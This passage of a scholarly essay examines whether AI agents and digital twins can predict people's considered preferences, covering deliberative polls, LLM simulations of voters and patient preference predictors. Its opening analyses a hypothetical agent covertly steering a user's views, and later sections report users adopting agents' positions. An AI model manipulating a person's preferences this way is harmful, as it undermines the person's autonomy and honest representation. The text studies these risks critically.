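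Kanwal and Tran see the danger of manipulation and add other requirements. One limits influence by comparing the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. Suppose Joan's support for closure, on a scale from 1 to 7, would have gone 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 over the month without the agent, but goes 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 with it. The differences are 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4, for a total of 12. If the designers allow a total of 5, the agent fails after all. They can also cap the difference at any one step.

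Because the comparison uses expected preferences, it can miss some influence. Suppose Joan would have stayed at 4 without the agent, but the agent picks one side's campaign at random and moves her to either 2 or 6. Her expected support is still 4, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the whole spread of outcomes instead of the average would fix this.

The limit also applies equally to good and bad influence. An agent that showed Joan the full traffic counts might change her preferences more than one that misled her. Kanwal and Tran address this partly with a separate rule that a system shouldn't, on average, increase the factual errors on which a person's preferences depend. An agent would break that rule if its ambulance stories led Joan to overestimate the delays.

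If an agent arranged for Joan to ride with the ambulance crew before she talked to the couple opposite, she would end the month with no false beliefs about the closure and no regrets about opposing it, so checking for either wouldn't reveal the agent's influence. Only the limit on influence could rule this out, and to apply it the designers would have to know whom Joan would have met first if the agent had left her alone.

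## Can models predict how a person's view would change with information and discussion?

Nobody can observe the month Joan would have had without her agent, but researchers can give real people information and time to discuss it, and compare their answers before and afterwards. A model that could forecast the later answers could arguably predict what people favour on reflection.

### Why a weekend of discussion can stand in for reflection

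The political scientist James Fishkin developed the *deliberative poll* in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them briefing materials that argue for and against each proposal, and bring them together, usually for a long weekend. Participants talk in small groups with a moderator, question experts who disagree, and then fill in the same questionnaire again in private. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues describe the aim as finding out what people would think of an issue after a proper chance to learn about it and discuss it.

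Some features of a deliberative poll resemble the conditions that philosophers put on reflection. Brandt, for example, wanted no outside pressure towards a conclusion. In a deliberative poll, experts with opposing views check the briefing materials, moderators keep their own opinions to themselves, and nobody has to vote in front of the group. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, add that people can accept the procedure as fair without agreeing on which way opinions ought to move.

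Hewitt and colleagues also found signs that opinions can shift in similar ways outside deliberative polls. They had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six language models, most of them about policies from four earlier deliberative polls. After about ten minutes, average opinions on the policies tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. Chats about travel had no such effect. Unlike the polls, the policy chats did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

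One objection is that a weekend of discussion falls short of what philosophers mean by reflection. Railton's adviser knows everything relevant, while a participant has only a booklet and a few days, often to cover several large subjects. Her conclusion may also depend on who is in her group, as Joan's depended on whether she met the ambulance crew first. Randomly assigning people to groups evens out this effect in the average, but any one participant's conclusion may still depend on the group she was in.

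She may not stand by her new view either. Fishkin and colleagues report that some effects of the poll they ran in 2019 faded in later surveys, and PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) refers to participants going back to their old views. The organisers reply, in Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, that participants voted a year later in line with the policy preferences they held after deliberating. Both could be true, since a person can return to her old view on one issue and still vote differently. Going back to an old view also doesn't show that it was the better considered one. The participants may have thought again, or they may have forgotten the arguments and returned to friends who all share the same views.

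The second questionnaire therefore records what people think after one good round of information and discussion. Their answers to it are probably closer to their reflective preferences than their first answers were. Researchers can also collect these answers, which isn't possible for the verdict of a fully informed adviser.

### How far 526 voters moved

The 2019 poll, America in One Room, brought 526 registered voters to Dallas. They met in groups of about 13 to discuss 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Another 844 voters answered the same poll questions without attending.

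The share of Republicans who wanted the country to take fewer refugees fell from 65% before the weekend to 34% afterwards. Democrats' support for a government-funded bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21%, and Republicans' support for rejoining a Pacific trade agreement rose from 23% to 62%. The parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that had sharply divided them. On a thermometer scale where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The average answers of the voters who stayed at home hardly changed.

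A twin that correctly gave a Republican's view of refugees on the Thursday could easily have been wrong about it by the Sunday.

### Giving the same briefing to a model

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested whether models could reproduce these changes. Their method, the Deliberative Polling Diagnostic, builds a profile of each participant from 13 demographic facts, such as party, age, income and state. The model answers a survey question as that person, with a number from 0 to 10. In a separate prompt, it reads the briefing materials and answers the question again without seeing its earlier answer. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions for all 526 profiles. Gemini answered 20 of the questions for all the profiles, and the other models answered 20 for 100 profiles.

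The most striking differences came from five questions about people in the other party. Participants said how much they agreed with statements such as "They just don't know enough" and "They are not thinking clearly".

| | Average change in hostility (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
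| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

People became slightly less hostile, but GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile. Three other models' personas became less hostile, but by much more than people did, and DeepSeek V3's barely changed. Wali and Tayyab think the models rely on stereotypes of partisans instead of the briefing, a tendency they call "self-sycophancy".

But the figure for people is too small. One of the five statements is friendly, saying that the other side has good reasons but that there are better ones against them. Agreement with it rose by 1.01 points, which was counted in the average as an increase in hostility. Reversing the sign for that statement gives −0.62 for people, +0.53 for GPT-5.1 and −1.31 for Gemini. GPT-5.1's change is still in the wrong direction, but Gemini's is about twice as large as people's rather than six and a half times.

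In another experiment, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as the history of pasta and the rules of chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than it fell among people who had spent a weekend with their political opponents. Articles like these give people no reason to feel that much warmer toward the other party, so some of the movement in the table probably comes from putting any long text before the question.

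The models also had less to respond to, because they only read the briefing, while the voters also argued about it for days and ate lunch with people who disagreed with them. Fishkin and colleagues say that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. If that was also true of these voters, DeepSeek V3's near-zero change might be the table's best prediction of what they would have said after only reading the briefing. Nobody measured that, so the study can't separate a model's failure to predict people from the effect of the discussion and contact that only the voters had.

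Wali and Tayyab acknowledge this limit, but their study has others. Thirteen demographic facts are little information for predicting anyone's views. In Park and colleagues' study, twins built from demographics predicted even present opinions barely better than guessing the most common answer. The models Wali and Tayyab used have since been superseded, and they had to reply with only a number, without reasoning first. Better models with more information about each person might predict more accurately.

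### Agents that change their minds without listening

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used newer models, again with reasoning turned off, and let them talk to one another. They gave each agent the profile of a fictional Korean citizen and put six agents in a group, three on each side of a policy question. In each of three rounds, the agents took turns speaking after reading everything said so far. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, and judges rated the exchanges as respectful and responsive, so the transcripts looked like good deliberation.

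Jang and colleagues then ran the same groups as monologues, in which each agent saw only its own earlier turns. The results were nearly the same. On whether protecting the environment should come before economic growth, an average of 5.7 of the six GPT-6-sol agents ended up in favour, whether or not they heard the others. In five of the six models, the overall difference between debate and monologue was less than half an agent per group. Individual groups did differ somewhat more than repeated monologues did, so hearing one another had some effect on the agents, but most of the change in their views didn't depend on it.

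Starting positions also had surprisingly little effect. On six of the seven questions tested this way, groups that began unanimously on one side ended close to groups that began unanimously on the other. If a twin of Joan behaved like this, it would finish its simulated month of reflection with the view the model tends toward, whatever Joan thought at the start.

Adding one line to the first-round prompt, reminding each agent which side it supported, sharply reduced the share of agents that changed sides. The share fell from 48% to zero for GPT-6-sol, and from 40–49% to 1–15% for the other models. A developer could therefore make Joan's twin more or less likely to change sides by removing or adding that line, without learning anything about how easily Joan changes her mind.

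### The Shin-Kori reactors

Jang and colleagues also compared their simulation with a real deliberation, South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The poll's committee released the records of its first survey, and the researchers used them to build 498 agents, matched to the panel's initial opinions, sexes and ages. Each profile listed age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then talked in groups of six.

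The table gives the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

| | At first | After information | After discussion | After monologue instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
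| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The real panel ended with a clear majority for resuming, but every simulated panel ended with a majority for halting. Yet when asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming.

A forecaster who assumed that the first survey's split would hold would have predicted 57.0% for the end and missed by 2.2 points. The simulated discussions missed by 10 to 29 points. Although the real panel's split among people with a view changed little, the undecided share fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. The main effect of the deliberation was that about a third of the panel formed a view, and they divided in roughly the same proportions as the people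 who already had one.

Telling each agent its real counterpart's first answer brought the final percentages closer to the panel's, to between 43% and 54%. But this was mostly because the agents adopted whatever side the prompt gave them. Among agents that had disagreed with the assigned side after reading the summaries, at least 88% ended up on it. In a related test, the researchers showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label for who had made it. GPT-6-sol agents switched sides 93% of the time when the argument was labeled as their own last turn, 34% when it was labeled as an expert's, and 18% when it was labeled as another participant's. Agents that so readily accept a view as their own because of a label are poor models of people weighing an argument.

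Giving agents people's real starting answers doesn't make groups of them interact like people either. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, using one agent per participant and starting each agent from that participant's pre-discussion answer. About a fifth of the people never posted, whereas the agents almost always did. In comparisons that allowed for differences in participation, the agent groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups.

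### A right answer and a right change

Two rows of the Shin-Kori table show that matching people's present answers is a separate ability from matching how those answers change. Claude-Haiku-5.5's initial figure was within six points of the real panel's, a difference small enough to be chance. After the information, its figure fell by 17 points, while the panel's rose by two. A researcher who had checked only the first survey would have had no warning of this. Qwen-3.8-flash was within about two points of the panel after the information, but only because its figure had fallen from 89% while the panel's rose.

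A model can also predict one person's current answers without predicting how they would change, or the reverse. A twin that simply repeated Joan's old answers would match her perfectly today and miss every change of mind. Another twin might correctly predict that traffic counts would move her two points towards closure on a seven-point scale, but get her current view wrong. The high accuracy scores in studies like Park's are for answers people gave without new information or discussion, so they give little support to a forecast of what those people would say after getting both. A defender of the knowledge thesis, who wanted a predictor to get both Joan's "no" and her later "yes" right, still needs separate evidence that it can predict the "yes".

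### Has anyone predicted one person's considered answer?

No published study appears to have given a twin a detailed file on one person and checked its forecast against that person's answer after a deliberative poll. Jang and colleagues couldn't do so because the Korean committee didn't release individual answers from the later surveys. Wali and Tayyab compared each GPT-5.1 persona with its real counterpart on the questions about the other party, but they gave the persona only the 13 demographic facts. When both the persona and the person moved, they moved in opposite directions 52.6% of the time on average, which is about what chance would produce.

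Researchers have tried to predict individual changes of mind in simpler settings. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, used an experiment in which 341 people rated how much they believed statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other people's ratings, and could then revise their own. Twelve open models were given each person's demographic details and a short personality profile, then did the same task with the same ratings from others. The models' changes correlated only weakly with those of the people they represented. Eleven of the twelve also followed other people's ratings more closely than the participants did, though for three of these the difference could have been chance. Proma and colleagues note that richer profiles might work better.

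*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used data from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their view. Eight models played the original poster and were tested on 3,016 pairs of replies, in which one reply had changed the poster's view and the other hadn't. The best model, GPT-5.5, picked the reply that had worked about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models knew nothing about the poster beyond the post itself, so the study mainly tests whether they can tell which arguments persuade people, rather than whether they know a particular person.

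*Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (Berjawi, 2026) reports a more favourable result. It simulated Twitter users' opinions about COVID-19 and the 2020 American election, and its errors for individual users were less than half those of the best standard mathematical model. But predicting how someone's opinions drift on a social network isn't the same as predicting what she would think after hearing both sides, and the drift may move her further from that view.

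*Capturing Opinion Shifts in Deliberative Discourse through Frequency-based Quantum deep learning methods* (2025) is the study closest in aim to this question. It uses a program to predict a participant's answers after a balanced presentation from her answers before it. The data came from just over a hundred university participants and concerned skincare safety, ketchup ingredients and storing data in DNA. The researchers then added responses written by language models, so a good score could partly reflect how well the program predicts those responses rather than people's.

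The data for a better test already exist in the public records of America in One Room, which include each participant's answers before and after the weekend. A researcher could give a twin one person's first questionnaire and the briefing, and have it forecast the second questionnaire. The twin's forecast would need to beat some simple predictors. On policy questions, participants gave the same number both times in about a third of cases, so copying the old answer would be right that often. A slightly better predictor would use the average change among similar people. Republicans who had answered 10 on cutting refugee numbers averaged 6.5 afterwards, so this predictor would guess 6.5 for any Republican who started at 10.

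The researcher would also need answers from the voters who stayed at home, to see how much answers change without the discussion. Some people who answer 10 one month will answer 8 the next without having thought about refugees, and a twin shouldn't get credit for predicting a change of mind when the person was only being inconsistent. To test twins built from as much information about each person as Park's, the organisers of a future poll would have to interview participants at length before the weekend begins.

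## Does it matter whether a prediction rests on the person's own reasons?

Researchers can check a forecast of a voter's considered opinion by asking the voter afterwards, but doctors often have to act for patients who can't say what they want and may never be able to. Bioethicists have long argued about how to work out what such patients would want, and for more than a decade about whether a correct prediction is good enough if it isn't based on the patient's own reasons.

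### Choosing as the patient would have chosen

In many countries, the person who decides for an unconscious patient, usually a relative, is supposed to use *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen rather than what the relative would want or thinks best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates the question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances, if he were able to decide, from the moral claim that doctors should then do it. A predictor can help only with the question of what the patient would have decided.

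The question comes up often in end-of-life care. David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that by some estimates someone other than the patient makes more than 75% of end-of-life decisions. He thinks only about 20% of people have named someone to decide for them.

Relatives predict patients' treatment choices only moderately well. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Researchers described hypothetical illnesses to patients who could still make decisions, asked which treatments they would want, and asked the surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. Surrogates were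 no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them.

### Guessing from similar patients

In 2014 Annette Rid and Wendler proposed a statistical aid called the Patient Preference Predictor. As Funer and Hempeler (2026) describe it in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, a large survey would ask people which treatments they would want in various medical situations and record their age, gender, religion, education, attitudes and experiences. When a patient lost the ability to decide, a model would compare his characteristics with the survey data and estimate the chance that he would want a given treatment. Some evidence suggests that such a model could predict patients' preferences as accurately as relatives do, using only basic demographic facts.

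In *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence* (2018), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compared this with a puzzle about courts. In a standard example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo that sold only 499 tickets. Any one spectator probably sneaked in, since 501 of them did, but it seems wrong to make a particular spectator pay damages on that evidence alone. Sharadin concluded that anyone who thinks this is a serious problem in court should have the same worry about the predictor. Other critics think that respecting a patient means starting from values he held himself, and that the habits of people who share his age and religion are no substitute.

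Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler (2022) replied in *Autonomy-based Criticisms of the Patient Preference Predictor* that such criticisms give no reason to reject the tool. Substituted judgment aims to give the patient the treatment he would have wanted, and a method that does this more often serves him better. The comparison with courts also has a weakness. A court without evidence about the individual can dismiss the case, but a hospital cannot avoid deciding, because leaving a patient on a ventilator is as much a decision as taking him off it.

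This reply doesn't fully answer the practical side of the objection. Suppose that 100 patients have the same age, religion and schooling, and 80 of them would refuse a ventilator. A predictor with only those facts returns "refuse" for all 100. It is right about 80, more than the 68 that surrogates would get right. But it is wrong about all 20 who would accept, whereas surrogates who were equally accurate about both kinds of patient would be right about roughly 14 of the 20. A patient whose wishes are unusual for his group would be much better off with surrogates, even though they are less accurate overall. Rid and Wendler meant doctors to use the predictor alongside relatives, which helps if the relatives know he is unusual.

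### A predictor built from one patient's words

A personalized version, called P4, is supposed to avoid the problem by predicting a patient's choice from what he has said and done. Developers would fine-tune a language model on material by or about him, such as interviews, questionnaires, health records and, with his consent, emails and social media posts. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends the idea against its published critics. Rid and Wendler are among the paper's eleven authors, and another owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

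Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, doubt that personal data would be enough. A fine-tuned model might still give the most common view in its original training data, while sounding convincingly like the patient because it uses his favourite phrases. The risk is real, since the digital twins that Peng and colleagues built from personality data resembled the generic model more than the people, although the twins built from long interviews and related survey answers did not.

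Starke and Jox also argue that respecting a patient would require more than accuracy, even if the model worked perfectly. In their view, whoever decides should understand and apply the patient's own reasoning, because an answer could be accurate "by pure chance". They add that only another person can fully respect someone's autonomy. They expect that relatives who merely consulted the model would soon find it impossible to overrule, so its predictions would in practice determine the decision.

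Earp and colleagues answer that knowing what a patient wants is useful even to someone who doesn't know why he wants it. If a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, his family can follow that wish without understanding it. They also doubt that relatives usually have the insight the critics describe, because relatives often predict wrongly. A model's output can also include reasons for people to check, which might include a 1990 email in which a patient wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive like that.

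A language model's stated reason may not be what produced its prediction, so the email doesn't show that the model followed the patient's reasoning. But if the email is genuine, it is evidence about the patient however the model arrived at its prediction. The family can read it and ask whether he still felt that way thirty years later.

In that case, the family may need only the email. Marchegiani (2026) describes the dilemma in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the patient's records contain relevant evidence of his wishes, people can examine it directly, with more context than a prediction preserves. If they don't, the model has to rely on patterns in the population, and its guess may sound specific to him when it isn't. Marchegiani would use AI to retrieve what the patient actually said.

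The dilemma is weaker for patients whose records contain many slightly relevant remarks but no decisive one. A man may never have mentioned ventilators but may have complained for years about depending on others, praised a friend who refused chemotherapy, and hated every hospital stay. A model might combine these clues better than a tired family could. But to infer his view on ventilators from them, the model has to use knowledge of how such attitudes go together in other people, as his daughter would. Personal and statistical evidence are therefore harder to separate than either side of the dispute suggests, though a prediction based on his complaints at least depends on something he cared about.

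### How accurate are the personal predictors?

Developers have begun to test prototypes. Despite their criticisms, Starke and Jox helped build one that used other machine-learning methods. Its average accuracy was up to 70.6%, about the same as that of relatives.

Earp and colleagues suggest that an interview-based predictor might do better, though they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own. They cite the 2024 version of the study of 1,052 Americans and their twins, and write that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the study's 85% is normalized accuracy, which is raw accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers, so it isn't directly comparable to the surrogates' raw 68%. If patients repeated their treatment choices about 80% of the time, as those participants did their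 survey answers, the surrogates' normalized accuracy would also be 85% (68/80).

All these scores come from people who could still say what they wanted. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check a prediction with a patient who dies, and that a patient who recovers may have been changed by the illness. They recommend also studying people who are about to lose the ability to decide, using only data from before the loss. This test would be closer to real cases, although the patients would still be describing a situation they weren't yet in.

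### Walter and the two predictors

Suppose Walter, a retired piano tuner of 79, is unconscious after a stroke and has caught pneumonia. He will probably die without a ventilator and survive with one, but if he survives he will need full-time care and, according to his doctors, will no longer be able to follow music. The hospital has two predictors of patients' choices, and both give the answer "refuse the ventilator".

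The survey predictor relies on the fact that 80% of men like Walter refuse when they would need full-time care. The letters predictor relies on forty years of his letters, in which he repeatedly says he could put up with almost anything as long as he had music. In this example, Walter would refuse, and for the reason found in his letters.

If only the right answer matters, the predictors are equally good for Walter, because he gets the treatment he would have chosen whichever one the doctors consult. The survey predictor's success isn't pure chance either, since it is right about four in five such men.

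The next morning a new scan shows that Walter's ability to follow music will survive. He will still need full-time care, so the survey predictor still returns "refuse". The letters predictor changes to "accept", which is what Walter would now choose. A prediction based on a person's reasons can change when the facts that matter to him change, so the doctors had good cause to prefer the letters predictor on the first day, even though both predictors gave the same answer then. When people want a prediction to rest on the right reasons, much of what they want is correct answers in cases that nobody has tested yet.

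Some critics would object even if the survey were so large and detailed that its predictor was right about Walter on both days and would be right about him in any other situation. They would say it still treats him as one of a type. But it is hard to see what Walter loses by this unless he would mind it, and people probably differ on whether they would.

A person's reasons also help determine which answer is right. Suppose Walter also needs antibiotics through a drip and has refused drips all his life because needles terrify him. A predictor could correctly forecast that he would refuse again. The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits his values. Earp and colleagues favor the choice that best fits his values, and say that doctors shouldn't withhold such drugs merely because a morbid fear of needles kept a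 patient from consenting.

That seems right about needles, but it weakens their claim that nobody needs to understand why a patient wants something. Telling a phobia from a conviction requires knowing something about the reasons behind a refusal. It also causes a problem for the accuracy scores, which count how often a predictor matches the patient's stated choice. If a frightened patient ticks "no drip", a predictor that returned the treatment best suited to his values would be marked wrong. To test whether a predictor does what Earp and colleagues want, researchers would have to find out which of a patient's choices the patient regards as mistakes.

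### Who said the predictor could decide?

Walter may also have had views about who should decide for him. Suppose he signed a form leaving all such decisions to his daughter Ruth, and told her he didn't want a computer involved. The letters predictor's answer is right and rests on Walter's own reasons, but the hospital still shouldn't use it to bypass Ruth. Walter may have known that she would sometimes guess wrong, but cared more that she could live with the decision.

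Suppose instead that he had read about both predictors and signed a form asking the hospital to follow the survey. Perhaps he disliked the idea of anyone reading his letters. The survey predictor doesn't use his reasons for refusing a ventilator, but by following it the hospital respects his decision about how others should decide for him. It would be odd to override that decision in order to treat him as an individual.

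Authorization can therefore justify using a predictor that doesn't follow a person's reasons, and a lack of authorization can rule out one that does. But a predictor can sometimes be acceptable without authorization. Most patients have left no instructions, and some have no relatives either. For them, Earp and colleagues argue, it is hard to think of a better way than a predictor to approximate their former wishes. On Moran's view, Walter would have settled the matter by thinking it through, and nobody can now do that for him. Someone still has to decide, though, and it seems better to do so with a decent guess about his wishes than without one.

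When relatives do decide, Earp and colleagues want P4 to be optional and the relatives and doctors to remain responsible. A reviewer of their paper doubted that it would stay optional in practice, because families might feel obliged to use it, especially if going against it upset the staff. Earp and colleagues accept the risk and propose small trials to measure the pressure people feel to defer. Such trials seem necessary, because no hospital had deployed an AI surrogate when Ars Technica asked researchers in October 2025, so nobody could say how families would react to one.

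### Advice people like and agents they would trust

People who can still decide for themselves also distinguish between a system that shares their reasons and one they would let act for them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 adults in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values and showed them eight everyday dilemmas. One was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three chatbots, each fitted to the participant's answers, gave advice.

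For someone who valued kindness above achievement, one chatbot recommended going to the party because it would show that she cared. Another recommended going because it would help her reputation. The third recommended staying at home because looking after a friendship also means not overstretching yourself. The researchers then asked which chatbot people would want to consult about a similar decision.

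In 40% of cases, people chose the chatbot that matched their reasons but made the opposite recommendation. In 31%, they chose the one that matched both their reasons and their supposed decision, and in 29%, the one that matched only the decision. The researchers suggest that people may like to hear an alternative argued from values they share. That makes sense for advice, which people are free to ignore.

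Another explanation is that the researchers misjudged some people's preferred decisions, which they had inferred from the questionnaire instead of asking. Someone who values kindness may still want to stay at home and prepare. The chatbot that was supposed to disagree with her would then have been the one that gave both her reasons and her answer. The study can't show how often this happened, so it is weak evidence that people prefer good reasons to the right answer.

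The results about delegation don't depend on that inference. Participants considered six new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job applicants, and could reject all three chatbots. For the same tasks, they rejected all three 12% of the time when choosing one to consult and 38% of the time when choosing one to act for them. Those who did pick a chatbot to act chose each of the three about equally often, so a chatbot that matched both a person's reasons and her likely decision had no clear advantage. The tasks were imaginary, and participants couldn't see what the chatbots would do in them.

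### What the word "twin" suggests

Permission is also worth less if the person has misunderstood what she is permitting. In *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) argue that the phrase "digital twin" encourages such misunderstandings. Engineers use the phrase for a model that is kept up to date with a physical system by sensors. By that definition, a car's dashboard display is a digital twin of the car, but a perfectly shaped 3D model that never changes is not. Engineers can also measure how closely the model follows the physical system.

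A language model with a file about Walter has no such connection to him. If he changed his mind about ventilators after his last interview, the file would not show it. The name may still lead people to expect the precision of an engineering model, or to feel they are dealing with Walter himself.

Annoni and colleagues consider three things the phrase could reasonably mean when applied to a person. On a behaviourist reading, the system only has to produce answers that the person or those who know him would recognise as his. A representational reading concerns what goes on inside the system, and a phenomenal reading concerns conscious experience. They conclude that current systems don't qualify on any of these readings. Their conclusion is most disputable on the behaviourist reading, which requires "strong similarity" without specifying how strong. The interview twins matched most of people's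 survey answers, but whether that is similar enough depends on how the answers will be used.

Taken literally, the "digital twin" metaphor supports a more cautious conclusion than the marketing does. Identical twins are two people, as Annoni and colleagues point out, and they can differ a good deal. If Walter had a twin brother who shared his upbringing and his love of music, the doctors would be glad to hear the brother's opinion, but they wouldn't treat his signature as Walter's. A patient who agrees to a digital twin because he believes it will be him speaking has not given informed consent to a prediction.

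Walter could give better consent if he saw the predictions while he was still well. Funer and Hempeler want developers to put more effort into tools that help people state their wishes in advance. Two of P4's commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggested combining this with prediction by having the model draft the patient's instructions for him to correct and approve. Walter could strike out "refuse a ventilator if in need of full-time care" and write in the part about music. The doctors would then have his answer, his reasons for it and his permission to use it.

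The draft might also influence what he approves. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system in development that learns a person's priorities from practice scenarios and shows which values each suggestion is based on. Users agreed with an early prototype 86.7% of the time. Choo, one of the researchers, warns in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* that such agreement could mean the system had captured people's values, or only that they had gone along with it. In about 12% of cases, the system recommended against a participant's first choice and its reasoning persuaded the participant. One participant said it had given her "words to describe what I'm feeling". Choo worries that someone who adopts a system's words may adopt its position too.

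## Do people endorse what their simulation chose, and what does endorsement prove?

Choo's worry also applies when we check a digital twin by showing people what it chose in their name and asking whether they stand by it. Suppose Joan's personal agent drafts a letter to the council against closing her road. She reads it and presses a button marked "Yes, this is my view". We would naturally conclude that the agent knew what she wanted.

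Asking people whether they endorse a simulation's answers has some advantages over scoring its accuracy. The simulation gets credit for an answer that a person prefers to her own, such as a "yes" when her "no" rested on a mistake. People can also endorse or reject answers to questions they have never been asked, for which researchers have no stated answer to compare with.

### Judging an agent by the outcome

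Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. An agent represents Joan well if her group would reach an equivalent decision with the agent in her place. The agent needn't copy her exactly, since it can phrase things differently without affecting the decision. But matching her remarks one at a time isn't enough either, because small differences can build up over several rounds of discussion. Their measure is

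max L(E[Q(ω*)], E[Q(ω̃)]),

where ω* is the outcome when the real people take part, ω̃ is the outcome when agents replace some or all of them, Q is what an outcome is worth to each participant, E is the average over chance, and L is the size of the difference. The maximum is over a range of decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes. An agent therefore does badly if any procedure in the range would produce a much better or worse result with the agent than with the person.

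To test the idea, Jarrett and colleagues used records of 1,662 discussions in the UK. In each, three to five people wrote opinions on a political question, a language model drafted a statement they might all accept, the people criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers trained other models to write a person's criticism from her opinion and the draft. One participant had warned that too severe a wealth tax would drive rich people out of the country, and the larger trained model made the same point in different words. The researchers used another model to predict how much people would agree with the revised statements. Predicted agreement was about the same whether the participants or the trained models wrote the criticisms.

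Untrained models lowered this predicted agreement, even when they replaced only one person in a group. But when another model compared the new statements with the originals, it rated them about the same however good the single replacement was. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediating model ignores criticisms that are out of line with the rest. If so, an agent could misrepresent the only dissenter in a group without much effect on the statement. Similarly, if Joan's street votes 30 to 10, her agent's vote doesn't change the result. Adding a procedure in which Joan has the deciding vote would expose a wrong vote by her agent, but the researchers would first have to know how she would vote and what each outcome is worth to her. For the value of outcomes, they relied on a model's predictions. They acknowledge that a representative's fidelity is "most solidly grounded in human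 endorsement", so their standard doesn't remove the need to ask people.

### What people think of their agents

Fell (2026), *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, is the most detailed attempt to ask people whether they endorse their simulation's answers. Twelve people in the UK helped build agents to answer questions about household energy on their behalf. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from a survey. In a video interview of about an hour, the person corrected the description, gave an opinion on a few scenarios, and then saw the agent's answers. If the two answers clearly differed, GPT-5 revised the description and, if there was time, the agent tried again.

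Later, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. Their comments at the end of the interviews had been slightly less enthusiastic. Fell classed eight as positive, two as middling and two as critical. One person thought the agent had captured 99% of her views, and another estimated about 75%.

The participants and their agents then separately answered questions about five new scenarios. Agreement between a person and their agent ranged from almost none to complete. People sometimes chose "neither support nor oppose", but the agents never did, and the agents chose "strongly" more often than people did. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when wind and sun were scarce, the agent supported it and the person opposed it. The agents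 did best on questions where people agreed with one another, because knowing the individual matters least there.

The participants never saw these results. They had judged their agents on the interview, where the answers they saw either matched their own fairly well or improved after a correction. Some participants also shifted their views towards the agent's. Fell calls the whole process an "overtrust engine". One participant wanted poorer households to get cheap electricity only at certain hours, partly so that people wouldn't sit watching television all day. The agent stressed how hard it can be for such households to change their routines. The participant decided that the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want", although it had disagreed with what the participant had just said.

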